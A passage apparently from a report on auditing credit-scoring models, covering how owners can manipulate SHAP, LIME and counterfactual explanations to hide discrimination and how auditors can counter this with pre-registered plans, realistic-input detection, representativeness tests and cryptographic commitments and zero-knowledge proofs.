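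| Share of the second group in the reference data | Group score of a second-group applicant | Group score of a first-group applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.27 | +0.03 |
| 50% | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| 90% | −0.03 | +0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | +0.30 |

The penalty in the bottom row has moved into the average output, which SHAP uses as its baseline. The toy lender's refused applicant scored −1 for income, +1 for debt and −5 for group when compared with both groups. Compared only with second-group applicants who have the same average income and debts, the applicant scores −1, +1 and 0, so income becomes the main reason given in the refusal letter.

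If every reference record has the applicant's own group value, filling in the group never changes the model's output. The score for group is then zero for any model, linear or not, however severely it discriminates. An auditor can therefore reject such reference data without knowing anything about the model.

In every row of the table, the two applicants' scores differ by exactly 0.30, the size of the penalty. An auditor can therefore recover the penalty, whatever the mix, by using the same reference data for everyone and comparing the groups. If each applicant is compared only with their own group, both scores are zero and the penalty doesn't show. In a non-linear model the difference is not constant, but using one reference for everyone still prevents this error.

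Stable results do not prove that the reference data are good. Some analysts replace the reference data with a few typical records found by K-means clustering. Hwang and colleagues found that this made results much more consistent across repeated runs. On the consumer credit data, however, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full reference data by more than the benchmark in 78% to 90% of comparisons. For a decision tree, the figure was 89%, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.

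### Is there a correct explanation to appeal to?

Bordt and colleagues argue that no single explanation is demonstrably right. If so, an auditor can't reject the alternatives as wrong, and it matters who computes the explanation. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, where everyone wants to understand the model, from adversarial ones, such as a contested loan refusal. In an adversarial setting, the party providing the explanation expects the recipient to use it as evidence and has no incentive to make it revealing.

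They then argue that an explanation method has access to the model's geometry, such as its slope at a point, the distance to the nearest different decision, or how a case compares with others. Each method summarises one of these properties, and a complicated model contains no further fact about which property was the real reason for a decision. Researchers can exclude methods that fail basic checks, such as those that give the same result whatever the model. But if two methods pass, neither is more correct than the other, just as there is no more correct way of sorting customers into clusters. An owner can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and a court has no standard by which to fault the choice. Access to the source code and training data would expose a badly implemented method but would not provide such a standard.

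Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the owner's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, on independent data that the examiner chooses.

This is convincing when the question is as vague as "why was this applicant refused?", but a narrower question can have a single answer. For example, the auditor can ask how much the toy lender's score would change if only the applicant's group were different, and the answer is 10 points. Reference data from only one group can't show the effect of group, so this question also rules out such data. Even then, if postcode partly stands in for group, someone has to decide whether the comparison should change the postcode too, which is more a legal question than a mathematical one.

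Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and that what matters is that the examiner designs and runs them. Their argument is therefore strong against accepting the owner's explanations as evidence, but much weaker against explanations that the auditor computes to answer a question fixed in advance.

### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

An auditor who receives explanations from the owner might still hope to detect selective reporting. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. Its fictional lender, like the bank in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, tells a refused woman that she would have got the loan with more income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man. Unlike the bank, this lender had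 stated a preference for explanations that change as few features as possible, and the explanation it withheld changes one feature rather than two.

Their definition starts from all the explanations that the owner's procedure could produce for a case x:

E(x) = {A(f, x) : f in F, A in M}

F is the set of models under consideration and M is the set of explanation methods, with each random seed counted as a separate method. A utility function scores the explanations, for example by how few features they change, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first.

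Hinns and colleagues then simulated owners who avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The simulations used census data, a random forest and DiCE, a widely used program for generating counterfactuals.

With full access, the auditor receives the code, the model, the seeds and the stated ranking rule, and can rerun everything. In one test, the owner claimed to generate ten counterfactuals with different seeds and return the one closest to each person's real data. The auditor needed to rerun the procedure for only ten people to find closer counterfactuals that the owner had not returned, which showed the claim was false. In another test, the owner claimed to return the counterfactual with the fewest changes. This rule produces many ties, so the owner could often avoid the sensitive features without breaking the rule. The auditor found no discrepancies in the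 first ten cases and eight in the first 100.

If 8% of cases contain a discrepancy, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of containing none, and the auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Because the auditor reruns a fixed procedure, a single discrepancy shows that the owner did not follow the stated rule.

With partial access, the auditor lacks some of this information, such as the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the counterfactual search, generated explanations with and without the sensitive features for each, and averaged the results over 500 people. In 25 of the 100 resulting pairs, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, so they scored better on a standard measure of quality. An auditor who could average many runs of both kinds might notice a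 difference, but the owner delivers only one run, so the auditor has nothing to compare it with.

An auditor who sees only the explanations is in the weakest position. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable if nothing restricts the model, the method or the ranking rule. A restriction can help. For example, if a lender claims to use a linear model, but its letters imply that a higher income would have helped women and hurt men, the claim must be false, because a weighted sum of income and sex cannot produce that pattern.

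Even when the auditor has full access, the owner can look at all the explanations first and then announce a respectable ranking rule that puts its preferred one first. Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. Rerunning the procedure on any number of cases can show that the explanations follow the stated rule, but not when or why the owner chose it.

Making the owner announce a rule in advance would not be enough either. A lender could openly promise to mention only things that applicants can change, such as income and debts. This is a reasonable policy for letters to applicants, who can act on such advice, but it guarantees that no letter ever mentions sex. The definition would not count this as cherry-picking. Hinns and colleagues set aside whether a rule is fair, but an auditor can't. The auditor has to set the rule for the explanations used in the audit, whatever rule the owner follows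 in its letters.

### Writing the plan before seeing the results

The auditor can remove most of the owner's freedom by fixing the explanation method and the data before anyone computes an explanation. The auditor starts with the question, because it determines which methods are relevant. For the toy lender, the question might be whether the model scores applicants from the second group lower than otherwise identical applicants from the first.

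Next, the auditor names the methods and settings: the software version, the number of perturbed inputs or reference records, and the list of random seeds. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring the seeds in advance or using a fixed protocol to combine results from several seeds. They also recommend stating the computing budget as a number of model evaluations instead of a time limit, because a faster computer would complete more evaluations in the same time and might return a different explanation.

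The plan then describes the reference population, which should include both groups in stated proportions. The auditor should use this population for every applicant. If there is a good case for two references, such as all applicants and all approved borrowers, the plan can specify both and require the auditor to report results for both.

The data should come from a source the owner does not control. A regulator may already hold loan records, and a consumer group can collect applications from volunteers. Both are better than invented applications, which the model may detect as artificial. But volunteers are seldom typical of all applicants, so the auditor should record how they were recruited and not treat their approval rates as those of the whole population.

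Finally, the plan specifies which result would count as a failure, and the auditor runs every planned analysis and reports all the results. Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating a SHAP analysis and reporting how much the rankings vary, rather than presenting a single run as the explanation. Repeating the analysis is practical for an audit. Their slowest reported configuration took about 24 hours on one graphics processor for 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds a case. At that speed, five runs on 300 cases would take about four hours.

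Reporting results from several methods is useful only if the auditor also explains why they differ. The toy lender's gradient of −10 for group agrees with its SHAP scores of −5 and +5, because those scores are also 10 points apart, but the figures would look inconsistent without that explanation. If one method shows a large effect and another shows none, the auditor should investigate before drawing a conclusion and should not average the results.

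An auditor can't take agreement between explanation methods as proof that the explanations are right, because the developer may have trained the model for agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes such training to spare users confusing results, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that the developer controls. The owner should therefore fix the model before learning which methods the auditor will use.

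### Testing a sample that the owner supplies

Sometimes only the owner has suitable data, and it can share only a sample. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study an arrangement in which the owner gives a sample to the auditor, the auditor calculates a fairness measure from it, and a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset checks whether the sample is representative.

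Their fairness measure is the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower group's rate of favourable decisions by the higher group's. A common rule requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The toy lender approves 40% of one group and 60% of the other, so its ratio is 0.67 and it fails.

The authority can compare the sample with the full data in several ways. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the shares of applicants below each credit score. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the records of one dataset would have to move to turn it into the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the relative frequencies of different kinds of record differ, and the maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of many functions of the data at once.

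To interpret a distance, the authority needs to know how far an honest sample would typically be from the full data. For all the tests except Kolmogorov–Smirnov, it estimates this by drawing many random samples of the same size from the full dataset and calculating the distance for each. It rejects the owner's sample if its distance exceeds 95% of these.

Lafargue and colleagues applied seven such tests to seven datasets, one with 5,000 records and six with 20,000. The simulated owner knew the tests, could try many samples in private, and submitted 10% or 20% of the records. The table gives the highest ratio that any sample reached without failing a test.

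| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income (5,000 records) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public insurance coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no increase |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

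On the first four datasets, the owner could improve the ratio somewhat but never came close to 0.8. On the last three, a sample could reach 0.8 undetected even at the larger size. Two of these had true ratios not far below 0.8, so a small distortion was enough. In the fraud data, only about 1% of records have the positive outcome, so a few dozen records decide the ratio. The tests work well against severe unfairness when the outcome is common, but poorly when the model narrowly fails or the outcome is rare.

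The toy lender falls in the weak zone because a small sample can easily differ from the full data by chance. If the authority draws 100 of its 1,000 applications at random, half from each group, there is about an 18% chance that the sample will show a ratio of 0.8 or more, although the true ratio is 0.67. The chance falls to about 8% with 200 applications and about 0.2% with 500. No test of representativeness can reliably reject a sample that could easily have arisen by chance. Lafargue and colleagues therefore call increasing the sample size the most effective measure, and advise combining several tests, since a sample that passes one may fail another.

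Combining tests also increases the chance of rejecting honest owners' samples. Each test wrongly rejects about 5% of honest samples, so an authority that rejects a sample for failing any one of seven tests could reject up to 35% of them. The real figure is probably lower because the tests overlap, but a single failure should still lead to a request for more data rather than an accusation. With stricter significance thresholds, the authority would reject fewer honest samples but miss more manipulated ones.

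An authority that holds the full dataset doesn't need the owner's sample, because it can calculate the ratio directly. The test is therefore mainly useful for finding out whether the owner misled the auditor. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the owner choose the sample, and to keep the right to request more data or see all of it.

If the data cannot leave the owner's premises, the owner can first fix a numbered list of all records, and the auditor can then name the numbers to examine. If the two parties generate those numbers jointly at random, neither could steer the selection. The owner could then no longer choose among real records, but could still falsify the list. To check the list, the auditor needs outside evidence, such as the number of applications the lender reported to its regulator, or a few hundred applicants' own copies of their letters.

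### Auditors can cherry-pick too

An owner could reasonably object that these rules transfer the power to cherry-pick from the owner to the auditor. A consumer group may want a striking result, and a commercial auditor may want to keep a client or win publicity. Ferry and colleagues cite research in which the explanation method and the type of explanation both affected how fair people judged a model to be. If an auditor tries 20 independent combinations of method, settings and reference data, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Publishing only that result would be as misleading as an owner publishing only its favourite explanation.

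An auditor can pre-register the audit plan, including the seeds, the reference population and the result that would count as a failure. Medical researchers do this with clinical trials so that they cannot later present whichever outcome looked good as the one they meant to measure. Hinns and colleagues propose fixed protocols mainly to constrain whoever provides the explanations, but a registered plan constrains the auditor just as much, because the owner can compare the published report with it and point out anything missing.

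An owner who reads the audit plan early can prepare the model for it, so the auditor can deposit the plan with a third party and reveal it only after the owner has finalised the model. The owner should still have a say in the general rules, such as which families of methods are acceptable and how large the sample must be. For banking and other high-stakes fields, Hinns and colleagues favour shared standards for methods, ranking rules and reporting, which would leave less to negotiate in each audit.

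Even a registered plan may specify a reference population that hides the problem, or miss a form of discrimination that nobody anticipated. Auditors should therefore remain free to explore the data, provided they label what they find as exploratory and test it again on a fresh sample. For example, if an auditor notices that the lender refuses young second-group applicants with high debts unusually often, they have good reason to draw several hundred more such applications and run the same analysis under a new registered plan.

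## Testing the model on inputs that look real

Even when the auditor chooses the method, the settings and the data, LIME and SHAP query the model on artificial inputs, many of which are unlike any real case. The model's behaviour on these inputs may differ from its behaviour on customers. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a dataset of house sizes and prices. To explain an output for a large house, SHAP replaces the price with prices from the reference data, so it also queries the model on large houses with very low prices. An owner can exploit this, and even a model not built to deceive may give odd outputs because it wasn't trained on such houses.

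An auditor can compare the model's decisions on artificial inputs with its decisions on real ones, or make the artificial inputs more realistic.

### Comparing artificial cases with real ones

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) takes the first approach. Its auditor can only query the model, and receives decisions without probabilities. The auditor also needs genuine cases collected independently of the owner.

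The defence relies on KNN-CAD, a detector that looks for decisions that are unusual for the kind of case. The auditor first sends the genuine cases to the model and stores its decisions. For each new input, KNN-CAD finds the most similar genuine cases (15 in the experiments) and divides them into those that got the same decision as the new input and those that got the other one. It summarises the distances to each set, in the experiments by taking the farthest member, and calculates

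score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

Suppose the toy lender approves an artificial application. Among the 15 nearest genuine applications, the farthest approved one is at a distance of 1 and the farthest refused one is at a distance of 3. The score is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the lender had refused the same application, the score would be 0.25. An input scores 1 if all its neighbours got the same decision as the input, and 0 if none did.

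KNN-CAD measures whether the model treats an input like the nearest real ones, not how strange the input is, so a very odd application can still score well. This suits an audit because the auditor is looking for changes in the model's behaviour.

CAD-Detect uses these scores to decide whether to raise an alarm about the model as a whole. The auditor fits KNN-CAD to 90% of the genuine cases and scores the model's decisions on the other 10%. LIME or SHAP then creates perturbed inputs from those held-out cases, and the auditor scores the model's decisions on these too. For each set of scores, CAD-Detect computes the area under the cumulative distribution, then subtracts the genuine cases' area from the perturbed inputs' area. Since the scores run from 0 to 1, each area is essentially one minus the average score, so the difference is how much lower the average score is for the perturbed inputs.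 CAD-Detect raises an alarm if this difference reaches a set threshold.

CAD-Defend repairs the individual explanations. Before LIME or SHAP fits its simple model, CAD-Defend scores the perturbed inputs, discards those below a cut-off and draws replacements until the method has enough. The explanation is then based on decisions that match how the model treats similar real people.

### How well the defence worked

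Carmichael and Scheirer tested the defence on three datasets: COMPAS, which covers about 6,000 defendants in Florida and their estimated risk of reoffending; German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants; and Communities and Crime, with about 2,000 US communities. For each dataset, they compared a model that behaved consistently against one or two models that hid their use of race or sex when given artificial inputs.

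The table shows the alarm score (the difference between the two areas) and the fidelity of the explanations. Fidelity measures how well an explanation's ranking matches the features the model uses on genuine cases. Even the consistent models have a fidelity of at most 0.31, so the other models' fidelity should be compared with theirs, not with 1. Where two figures appear, they are for two concealing models.

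| Dataset and method | Alarm score, consistent model | Alarm score, concealing models | Fidelity, consistent model | Fidelity, concealing models | Fidelity, concealing models with CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.28, 0.26 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
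| German Credit, SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.20, 0.31 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.30 |

With SHAP, any alarm threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 caught every concealing model without a false alarm. With LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. That range is about as wide as the standard deviation of the alarm scores between repeated runs, and Carmichael and Scheirer identified it after seeing the results, whereas an auditor has to set the threshold in advance. A threshold of 0.06 would have left a comfortable margin on both sides for SHAP, but no threshold would have done so for LIME.

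SHAP was easier to defend because its perturbed inputs are more realistic. It combines the applicant's values with values from reference records, while LIME adds random noise to every feature. A consistent model makes more unusual decisions on LIME's inputs, which raises its alarm score and makes it harder to distinguish from a concealing model.

Realistic inputs also make discrimination harder to conceal, because an owner that can't recognise the test inputs can only pass by discriminating less. The simulated owner's accuracy at telling test inputs from real ones, averaged over the two kinds, was 99% for LIME but only 71% to 85% for SHAP. On German Credit, where the owner was least accurate, the concealing model departed from the discriminatory rule it was meant to follow for 17% of real applicants.

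CAD-Defend restored fidelity to within 0.03 of the consistent model's, or above it, in every case. The averages do not show one partial failure. For one of the concealing models on Communities and Crime, LIME with CAD-Defend ranked race second more often than before but still did not rank it first, although CAD-Detect did flag that model.

The filter can also discard useful inputs. The cut-off listed for CAD-Defend in the experiments is 0.75, so an input with neighbours of both kinds is kept only if the farthest one with the other decision is at least three times as far away as the farthest one with the same decision. Many inputs near the border between approval and refusal will fail this test even if the owner is honest, and those inputs show most clearly what changes a decision. Losing them did little damage in these experiments, where each model based its real decisions on one feature,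 but it could matter more for a model that uses twenty.

### Making the artificial inputs realistic

To avoid implausibly cheap houses, SHAP could replace a hidden price only with the prices of houses of the same size. The expected output when only the features in S are known would then be

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

which is the average output over real cases that share the known values. With more than a few features, hardly any real cases do, for the same reason that applicants seldom fall in each other's regions. The auditor therefore needs a data generator, a program that learns how features vary together and produces plausible new cases.

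Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three data generators. The first builds random decision trees from the training data, sets some features by following a path down a tree, and draws the rest from the values of records at the end of that path. The second describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clusters and samples from them. The third is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and reconstructs it with some random variation. The simulated owner had the same generators, and the researchers counted a deception as successful if the explanation did not rank the protected attribute first.

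The tree and cluster generators made LIME much harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the generators failed to reproduce strict relationships among that dataset's 100 features. For example, the racial shares of a community's population must add up to 1, so a model can detect an artificial community whose shares do not. The autoencoder made LIME easier to deceive, perhaps because its settings were badly chosen.

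SHAP did best with the tree generator, but remained easier to deceive than the improved LIME. The generators give LIME complete new records, while SHAP still combines generated values with the applicant's own, which may produce implausible records. SHAP's advantage in Carmichael and Scheirer's tests therefore applies only to the ordinary versions of the two methods. A third method, IME, estimates Shapley values by direct averaging instead of fitting a simple model. It was already quite robust with ordinary sampling, and although it is slower, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja recommend it for sensitive cases.

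A generator is only as good as the data it learns from, so one proposal is for the law to give inspecting authorities access to the training data of sensitive models. Baniecki and Biecek describe two other approaches. One is a version of SHAP that draws replacement values from the neighbourhood of the case, which needs enough real cases nearby. The other is a version of LIME that follows user-written constraints, such as a rule that taxes can't exceed income. Someone who knows the field has to write the constraints, and according to Carmichael and Scheirer, the method needs discrete data.

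Statisticians have a related tool called the knockoff, an artificial copy of a feature that keeps its relationships with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. Baniecki and Biecek report that SHAP resisted deception when it replaced hidden values with knockoffs. But *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) warns that knockoffs match the distribution of the original features only under conditions that most realistic datasets don't meet.

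### Gradients along the directions in which real data vary

An auditor who has the model's weights can avoid artificial inputs by computing gradients at real cases. But a gradient still describes changes to one feature at a time, which may never happen in reality. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes a bank that records each applicant's sex, income and taxes, with taxes always 40% of income. No real applicant's taxes change without a change in income, so an auditor can't infer the model's slope in that direction from its decisions on real applicants. An owner can therefore change the gradient without changing the decision on any real applicant.

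Anders and colleagues remove the part of the gradient that points in such directions. If P is the projection onto the directions in which real data vary, the restricted gradient is

ĥ(x) = P ∇f(x)

Two models that give the same output for every possible real case must have the same slopes along these directions, and therefore the same restricted gradients. So an owner can't change the explanation without changing the output for some real case. This guarantee is stronger than any that the sampling methods offer, but it assumes that the auditor knows the directions exactly.

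In the bank example, the directions follow from the tax rate. Elsewhere, the auditor has to estimate them, either by fitting a flat surface through the nearest real cases or by training an autoencoder. Fitting a surface worked for small images of handwritten digits and clothing. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the nearest images were too far apart for this, and the autoencoder method took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Restricting gradients to the estimated directions made them much harder to manipulate, though not impossible, even when Anders and colleagues trained models specifically for that purpose.

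Estimating the directions from neighbours can also go wrong without any manipulation. If all of an applicant's nearest neighbours belong to the same group, the projection sets the score for group membership to zero, as SHAP does when all its reference data come from one group. The auditor should check that both groups appear among the neighbours.

### Combining explanations and scoring them

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, try a much simpler defence, which multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. Used alone, SHAP starts to lose accuracy early but declines gradually as the simulated owner gets better at recognising artificial inputs, while LIME stays accurate for longer and then fails abruptly. They measure the owner's skill by the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector. On COMPAS, the only dataset they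 used, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the owner's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

The simulated owner in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments recognised LIME's inputs almost perfectly, so an F1 score of 0.75 is a low standard. Chauhan and colleagues concede that they did not build an adversary to attack SHLIME itself, so the comparison with LIME and SHAP is not on equal terms. Multiplying the scores also loses information. The method treats SHAP scores as lying between 0 and 1, but they can be negative, like the toy lender's −5 for group, and the product of two negative scores is positive.

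AXE tests an existing explanation using only real cases. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, reason that the features an explanation calls important should help predict the model's decisions. (A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well.) For each case, AXE takes the explanation's top features, finds the real cases closest to it on those features alone, and predicts the model's decision from its decisions on those cases. The score is the share of correct predictions.

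Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models, built from the same three datasets, that conceal their use of a protected attribute. AXE always scored the correct explanation, which named the protected attribute, above the false ones. The correct explanations scored between 0.955 and 1.000, and the false ones that the models were designed to produce scored between 0.680 and 0.765. Two older measures are based on how much the output changes when important or unimportant features are perturbed. One failed on three of the ten models and the other on seven. Both query the model on artificial inputs, so the same concealment works against them.

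AXE needs no artificial queries, which makes it attractive to an auditor who has only applications, decisions and explanations. Close neighbours are also easy to find when an explanation names one important feature, but they get harder to find as it names more. However, the test was simple, because Rawal and colleagues constructed the explanations by hand and made a single feature important in each.

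The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. In German Credit, the false explanations scored 0.68 and 0.69. About 69% of the applicants in that dataset are men, whom the models favoured, so predicting a favourable decision every time would do just as well. In Communities and Crime, features that the models never used on real data scored up to 0.79, because AXE scores a feature by how well it predicts decisions, whether or not the model uses it.

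### Queries, clean data and unusual people

Filtering explanations takes many queries. LIME used 5,000 perturbed inputs per explanation in Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, so explaining 300 decisions would take 1.5 million queries, or about 3 million if CAD-Defend rejected half of the inputs. The owner may charge for queries or notice the traffic. Detection takes far fewer queries. On COMPAS, the alarm score became stable after about 1,000 perturbed inputs, and KNN-CAD performed almost as well with a tenth of the data. It therefore makes sense to run CAD-Detect first and filter the explanations only if it raises an alarm. Carmichael and Scheirer also advise auditors to send queries slowly and mix together those about different cases.

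The CAD-Detect paper does not test an owner who conceals only occasionally, and it cites work showing that infrequent manipulation is hard to detect. The defence also assumes that the model decides the auditor's real cases as it normally would. If the owner recognises the auditor's account and returns fair decisions for everything it sends, the decisions on real and artificial inputs will agree and CAD-Detect will miss the manipulation. The auditor can check for this by comparing the decisions it receives with those that real applicants received.

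The genuine cases must also be representative, which is difficult to ensure for unusual people. By default, KNN-CAD sets its cut-off so that the lowest-scoring tenth of genuine cases fall below it. These are real people whose decisions differ from those of their nearest neighbours. A data generator can similarly fail to produce people of some kind if its training data contains too few examples of them.

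Filtering with CAD-Defend can hide discrimination against a small group. Suppose that 10 of a lender's 1,000 applicants belong to a small minority, and the lender refuses all of them while approving otherwise similar people. At least six of a minority applicant's 15 nearest neighbours must come from outside the group, and if other features dominate the distance, nearly all of them will. The refusal then looks abnormal, and CAD-Defend may discard the inputs that would have revealed the discrimination. Before filtering, the auditor should check whether one group is over-represented among the genuine cases below the cut-off.

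### Credit for a feature the model never uses

When features are correlated, another drawback of explanations based only on realistic inputs is that they can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. In the bank example, suppose the model's weights are 0.9 for sex, 0.1 for income and 0 for taxes. The restricted gradient is about 0.9 for sex, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. Taxes get some of the credit because they always rise with income.

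The effect is larger when one of the correlated features is a protected attribute. In a simplified example, applicants belong to two equally large groups, and postcode matches group nine times out of ten. One lender subtracts 10 points for membership of the second group, and another subtracts 10 points for a second-group postcode. The table shows the SHAP scores of a second-group applicant with a second-group postcode.

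| Feature the lender uses | Ordinary SHAP: group | Ordinary SHAP: postcode | SHAP on realistic inputs: group | SHAP on realistic inputs: postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | −5 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Postcode | 0 | −5 | −2 | −3 |

Ordinary SHAP identifies the feature in the formula, but it relies on unrealistic inputs that an owner can exploit. With realistic inputs, postcode also gives information about group, so the two features share the credit. This can help an auditor looking for proxies, because the second lender's −2 for group shows that its postcode rule disadvantages the second group. But the −2 doesn't prove that the formula contains group. AXE has the same problem, since an explanation naming only postcode would score about 0.9 for the first lender.

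The auditor can tell the two lenders apart by looking at real applicants whose postcode and group do not match. Among 1,000 applications, there would be about 50 second-group applicants with first-group postcodes and about 50 first-group applicants with second-group postcodes. Of these 100 or so applicants, the first lender penalises those in the second group, while the second lender penalises those in the first. The auditor should be able to see this by comparing people with similar incomes and debts. If postcode and group always matched, the auditor could not tell the lenders apart using real applicants and would have to examine the model itself.

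## Binding the owner to one model with cryptography

A lender can replace its model after passing an audit. If it keeps its weights secret, outsiders also can't tell whether a refusal and the explanation in the refusal letter came from the same model. Two cryptographic tools help with both problems. A commitment fixes a model without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular result came from that model.

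### Fixing a secret model

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, describe a commitment scheme as an algorithm

com = Commit(m; ρ)

which turns a message m and a random number ρ into a short string. For the toy lender, m would be the four numbers in its formula: 20, 0.5, −1 and −10. The lender publishes the string and keeps m and ρ secret.

The scheme must be binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a second message that fits the same string. If the lender later reduces the penalty for the second group from 10 points to 5, the new formula won't match the published string. The scheme must also be hiding, meaning that the string reveals nothing about m. If the string were computed from m alone, without ρ, a competitor could try likely formulas until one produced the lender's string.

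A commitment shows only that the owner had settled on a model by the time the commitment appeared, so its value depends heavily on its date. It does not show that the model is fair or even that it works. An auditor can also publish a commitment to the audit plan and reveal the plan after the owner has finalised the model, without needing a third party to keep the plan safe.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

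The owner could open the commitment by revealing m and ρ, but then the model would no longer be secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. With such a proof, an applicant can convince the agency that their income is below the limit without stating the income. In general, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

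C(x, w) = y

where C is a public calculation, x is the public input and y is the public result. In the example, x is the limit, w is the income and y is "true". For the toy lender, x is an application, w is the formula behind the commitment, and y is "refuse".

Cryptographers require three properties of such a proof. It is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier. It is sound if a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of something false. It is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

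Many proof systems let a verifier check a calculation without seeing it or repeating it. They rewrite the calculation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers and encode all the intermediate values in a polynomial. The prover commits to the polynomial, and the verifier then tests it at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. With a degree of one million and 2⁶⁴ possible points, a false polynomial has less than a one in ten trillion chance of passing a single test. In practice, a hash function usually picks the points, so the prover can send the whole proof as a file.

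### Proving an explanation

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to LIME. Before any customer applies, the owner publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a secret random number r₁. The model's architecture is public, and the explanation settings are either public or also committed.

The customer then sends an application together with their own random number, r₂. The sum r₁ + r₂ is the key of a hash function whose outputs determine the perturbed inputs. The owner fixed r₁ before seeing r₂, and the customer never learns r₁, so neither can control the sampling. This prevents the owner from running LIME with several seeds and sending the most flattering result.

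Next, the owner runs the model on the application and on every perturbed input, and proves that each prediction came from the committed model weights. The proof also covers the distance weights, using a table of precomputed values to check them because exponentials take a lot of computation to prove.

The last step is to prove that the owner fitted LIME's simple model correctly. Fitting means finding the feature weights w that minimise

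P(w) = (1/2n) ‖Xw − y‖² + α‖w‖₁

where X holds the n perturbed inputs, y holds the model's predictions for them, and α sets a penalty that pushes the weights of unimportant features to zero. (The distance weights are already multiplied into X and y.) Solving this inside a proof would be slow. Yadav and colleagues instead let the owner solve it in the ordinary way and prove that the answer is nearly the best possible. They use a second formula, called the dual:

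D(v) = −(n/2) ‖v‖² − vᵀy, with every entry of Xᵀv between −α and α

For every permitted v, D(v) is at most the minimum of P. The owner supplies a w and a v and proves that the duality gap, P(w) − D(v), is at most a small number ε. This means no other weights could improve on w by more than ε.

For a single perturbed input with one feature of value 1, a prediction of 2 and α = 0.5, the best weight is 1.5, which gives P = 0.875. The owner can prove this with v = −0.5, which makes D also 0.875 and the gap zero. If the owner claimed a weight of 0, P would be 2 and the gap would be at least 1.125, because no permitted v makes D larger than 0.875. The check would therefore reject the weight of 0 without anyone having to calculate the correct weight.

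The tolerance leaves the owner some freedom. In this example, any weight from 1.4 to 1.6 passes when ε is 0.005, and in a real explanation an owner could use that freedom to swap two features with nearly equal weights. The auditor should therefore choose ε along with the other settings.

The customer receives a decision, a list of the most important features and a small file. By checking the file against the published commitments, the customer can verify that the committed model produced both the decision and the explanation, and that the owner ran LIME as specified. The customer doesn't need the weights or the many letters from other customers that a consistency check would require. But the customer must make sure that everyone is checking against the same commitments, or the owner could use a different model for each customer.

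### The cost for a small model

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three datasets with 14 to 23 features, using neural networks with two layers of 16 units each and forests of five or six decision trees. Each explanation used 300 perturbed inputs and listed five features. They averaged the results over 50 cases on a server with 64 processors. For the networks, proving a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking the proof took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was at most about 13 KB.

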